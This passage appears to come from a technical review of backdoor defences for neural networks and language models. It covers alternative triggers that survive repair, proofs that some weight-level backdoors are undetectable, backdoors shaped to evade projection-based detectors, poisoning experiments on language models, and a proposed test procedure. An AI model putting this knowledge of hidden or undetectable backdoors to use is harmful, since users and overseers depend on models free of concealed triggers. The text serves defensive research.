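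In each of these tests, the researchers who built the defence also designed the attack on it. They had little reason to spend months looking for a better attack, so a defence that passes such a test may still fail against a more motivated attacker.

### A suppressed trigger does not prove removal

Repair methods usually count as successful when the known trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested whether other inputs could still produce the target class through the same internal mechanism. The researchers repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two published methods, BAN and NAD. They then searched for alternative triggers, which are small changes to individual images that would move the activations along the original trigger direction.

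| Attack | Known trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Known trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The known trigger mostly did no better than chance, about 10% with ten classes. A low attack success rate on that trigger therefore doesn't prove that the repair removed the backdoor.

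The table does not show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can mislead ordinary classifiers too, and the paper did not run its search on models that were never poisoned. On the BadNets model before any repair, a standard search that ignored the trigger direction sent 98.18% of images to the target class. A defender can easily add the missing control by running the same search on the repaired model and an unpoisoned one, targeting each class in turn with the same limit on pixel changes. If the old target class is no easier to reach than the others, and no easier than in the unpoisoned model, the defender has much less reason to think the backdoor survives.

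### What theory rules out

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every possible backdoor. They gave their hypothetical detector more than a real defender has, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed. It has to decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the data. To keep its error probability at or below α in every case, the number of training samples N must satisfy

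N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √((log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

Here |X| is the number of possible samples, and β sets how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. For large |X|, the required N grows roughly with √(β|X|). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum is about 10 samples for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), 10⁹ for Adult (a census table), and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 (a set of images). If the number of possible samples is infinite, every detector has some case where it does no better than guessing.

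An artificial example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over every possible arrangement of pixels, and the attacker's images over a random thousandth of those arrangements. The two distributions barely overlap, but both look like noise to a defender who doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose. The defender can distinguish them only because images from the smaller set repeat sooner, and, as in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about √(β|X|) samples.

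Real photographs are far more regular than this, so detection on CIFAR-10 may still be possible despite the huge numbers. But a detector must rely on some assumption about the data or the attacker. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in specific settings, and prove that detection is always possible when the number of possible samples is small enough relative to the amount of data.

Some detectors project every sample onto one fixed direction and test whether the projections look normal. An attacker who knows the direction can choose a backdoor that leaves the distribution of projections unchanged. In a two-dimensional example constructed to show this, half of the 150 samples were backdoored, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm. Any detector that relies on a single direction known to the attacker probably has the same weakness.

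Work from cryptography places a different limit on the inspection of finished models. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from normally trained ones, even with the full architecture and all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this definition in 2022, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a large class of deep networks, in which the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models are so close that even a defender with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

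Activations on a clean input depend only on the input and the weights. If the weights of clean and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution, then so do the class prototypes, the class directions and any score computed from them, and no choice of layer or threshold could make a model check work. But the backdoor in this result lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as a trigger that sends any image to "bird". The result also applies only when the model is examined without the attacker's special inputs, so it doesn't rule out a detector that examines those inputs when they arrive.

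*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that hides a signal in the weights of fully connected layers. Under the paper's assumptions, finding the signal is as hard as a version of sparse principal component analysis, which means detecting a direction with few non-zero entries in noisy, high-dimensional data. The backdoor-free model it uses for comparison also has random noise added to its weights. A defender with an exact copy of the original model could compare it with the model being tested.

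### Poisoning alone leaves a way to learn the trigger

These constructions require control of the training process or the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a result that favours the defender when the attacker can act only through the labels of poisoned data. The network then has to learn from labelled examples which inputs carry the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning cannot plant the backdoor either.

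Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule for which number sequences count as triggered. The first kind depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. The second kind combined all the positions in a way that is very hard to learn. Both sides' accuracy on it stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. For three published text attacks, the defender's average accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, close to the attacker's.

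The proof does not cover how a defender would obtain representative triggered examples, which is the main difficulty in practice. Kaneko tried generating them with PICCOLO, an existing method that reconstructs triggers from a model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases that had to appear together, but with ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The proof also assumes that triggered inputs look the same in training as in use, but some attacks use a fainter trigger during training.

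### What published tests leave out

Few published tests come close to the conditions that matter according to theory. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the defences in their review were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. (They write in their introduction that such tests are almost never done, which doesn't fit this count.) Only about 5% reported running time. According to Pichler and colleagues, almost all defence papers evaluate only backdoored models and leave out the false positive rate on clean ones.

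Abad and colleagues' own experiments show why these gaps matter. They tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 and found that attack success after the defence, averaged over several attacks and networks, was 41.4% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 63.5% at 1% and 95.3% at 20%. CIFAR-100's small classes explain much of this. If the poisoned images are all relabelled to a single target class, they make up a third of that class at a 0.5% rate and 95% of it at a 20% rate. A test at one rate on CIFAR-10 would have missed this pattern.

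Testing a defence only on hard attacks can miss failures on simple ones. With one clustering defence in place, BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the comparison, still had a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100. Results also varied by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

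### A test procedure

The following procedure draws on Abad and colleagues' recommendations and the failures described above. It applies to all three tasks, so "item" can mean a training sample, a live input or a whole model.

1. **Write down what the defender has.** This includes the number of clean samples per class, where they come from, and whether the defender can see the training data. A detector that needs the poisoning rate or the target class should get an estimate, not the true value.
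2. **Set every threshold on clean data.** Choose the layers and the threshold before looking at any poisoned item, and keep some clean data aside to measure the false positive rate. Repeat with several random reference sets.
3. **Run the detector on clean controls.** Train models on unpoisoned data in the same way as the backdoored ones. Include some with a class that is unusually large or has obvious subgroups. For a defence that removes data or changes the model, measure how much accuracy it costs when there is no attack.
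4. **Choose attacks that differ in kind.** A reasonable set has a fixed patch, a change to the whole image, a warp, a trigger that differs for each image, a clean-label attack, an attack limited to one source class, an attack with several targets, and one that reduces separation. Add an attack aimed at the detector under test, preferably designed by someone else.
5. **Vary the poisoning rate.** Abad and colleagues used 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus zero. State the poisoned share of the target class as well, and check that each attack works when there is no defence.
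6. **Vary the network and the data.** Use at least one convolutional network and one vision transformer, and at least one dataset with many classes.
7. **Repeat each condition with new random seeds.** Report the spread as well as the average.
8. **Report each attack and each layer separately.** Give the true positive rate at the threshold chosen in step 2. The best layer for each attack is useful to know, but a defender could not have chosen it in advance.
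9. **Check what remains.** After screening or repair, measure the success of the known trigger and search for other routes to the target class. Compare both results with an unpoisoned model.

Step 3 needs more models than most studies use. If a detector flags none of ten clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need to test 59 clean models with no false alarms.

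The full procedure would require training 960 backdoored models to cover eight attacks at four poisoning rates, on two networks and three datasets, with five seeds each. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days, and at that pace 960 runs would take about two months. A researcher with less computing time can drop some combinations, but it makes more sense to drop a second patch attack than the only clean-label attack.

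### From detection rates to useful alarms

Even a detector that passes these tests may be impractical if triggered inputs are rare. Take a true positive rate of 98.09% and a false positive rate of 1.34%, the CIFAR-10 averages for layer-wise feature analysis, and suppose that one input in 10,000 carries a trigger. In a million inputs, the detector would produce:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
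| Triggered | 100 | About 98 |
| Clean | 999,900 | About 13,400 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If π is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In this example it is 0.73%. A person who needed ten seconds to check each alarm would spend about 37 hours finding the 98 triggered inputs.

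Raising the true positive rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only two correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a defender would need about 30,000 clean test inputs without a false alarm, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

An operator could instead pass every flagged input to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 96 triggered inputs and 180 clean ones would remain, and 35% of the final alarms would be real. But two detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag the same unusual penguin image. A second check that doesn't use activations, such as blurring the image and seeing whether the label changes, is more likely to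 remove those false alarms. The test procedure should therefore measure the two detectors together on the same clean inputs instead of multiplying their separate error rates.
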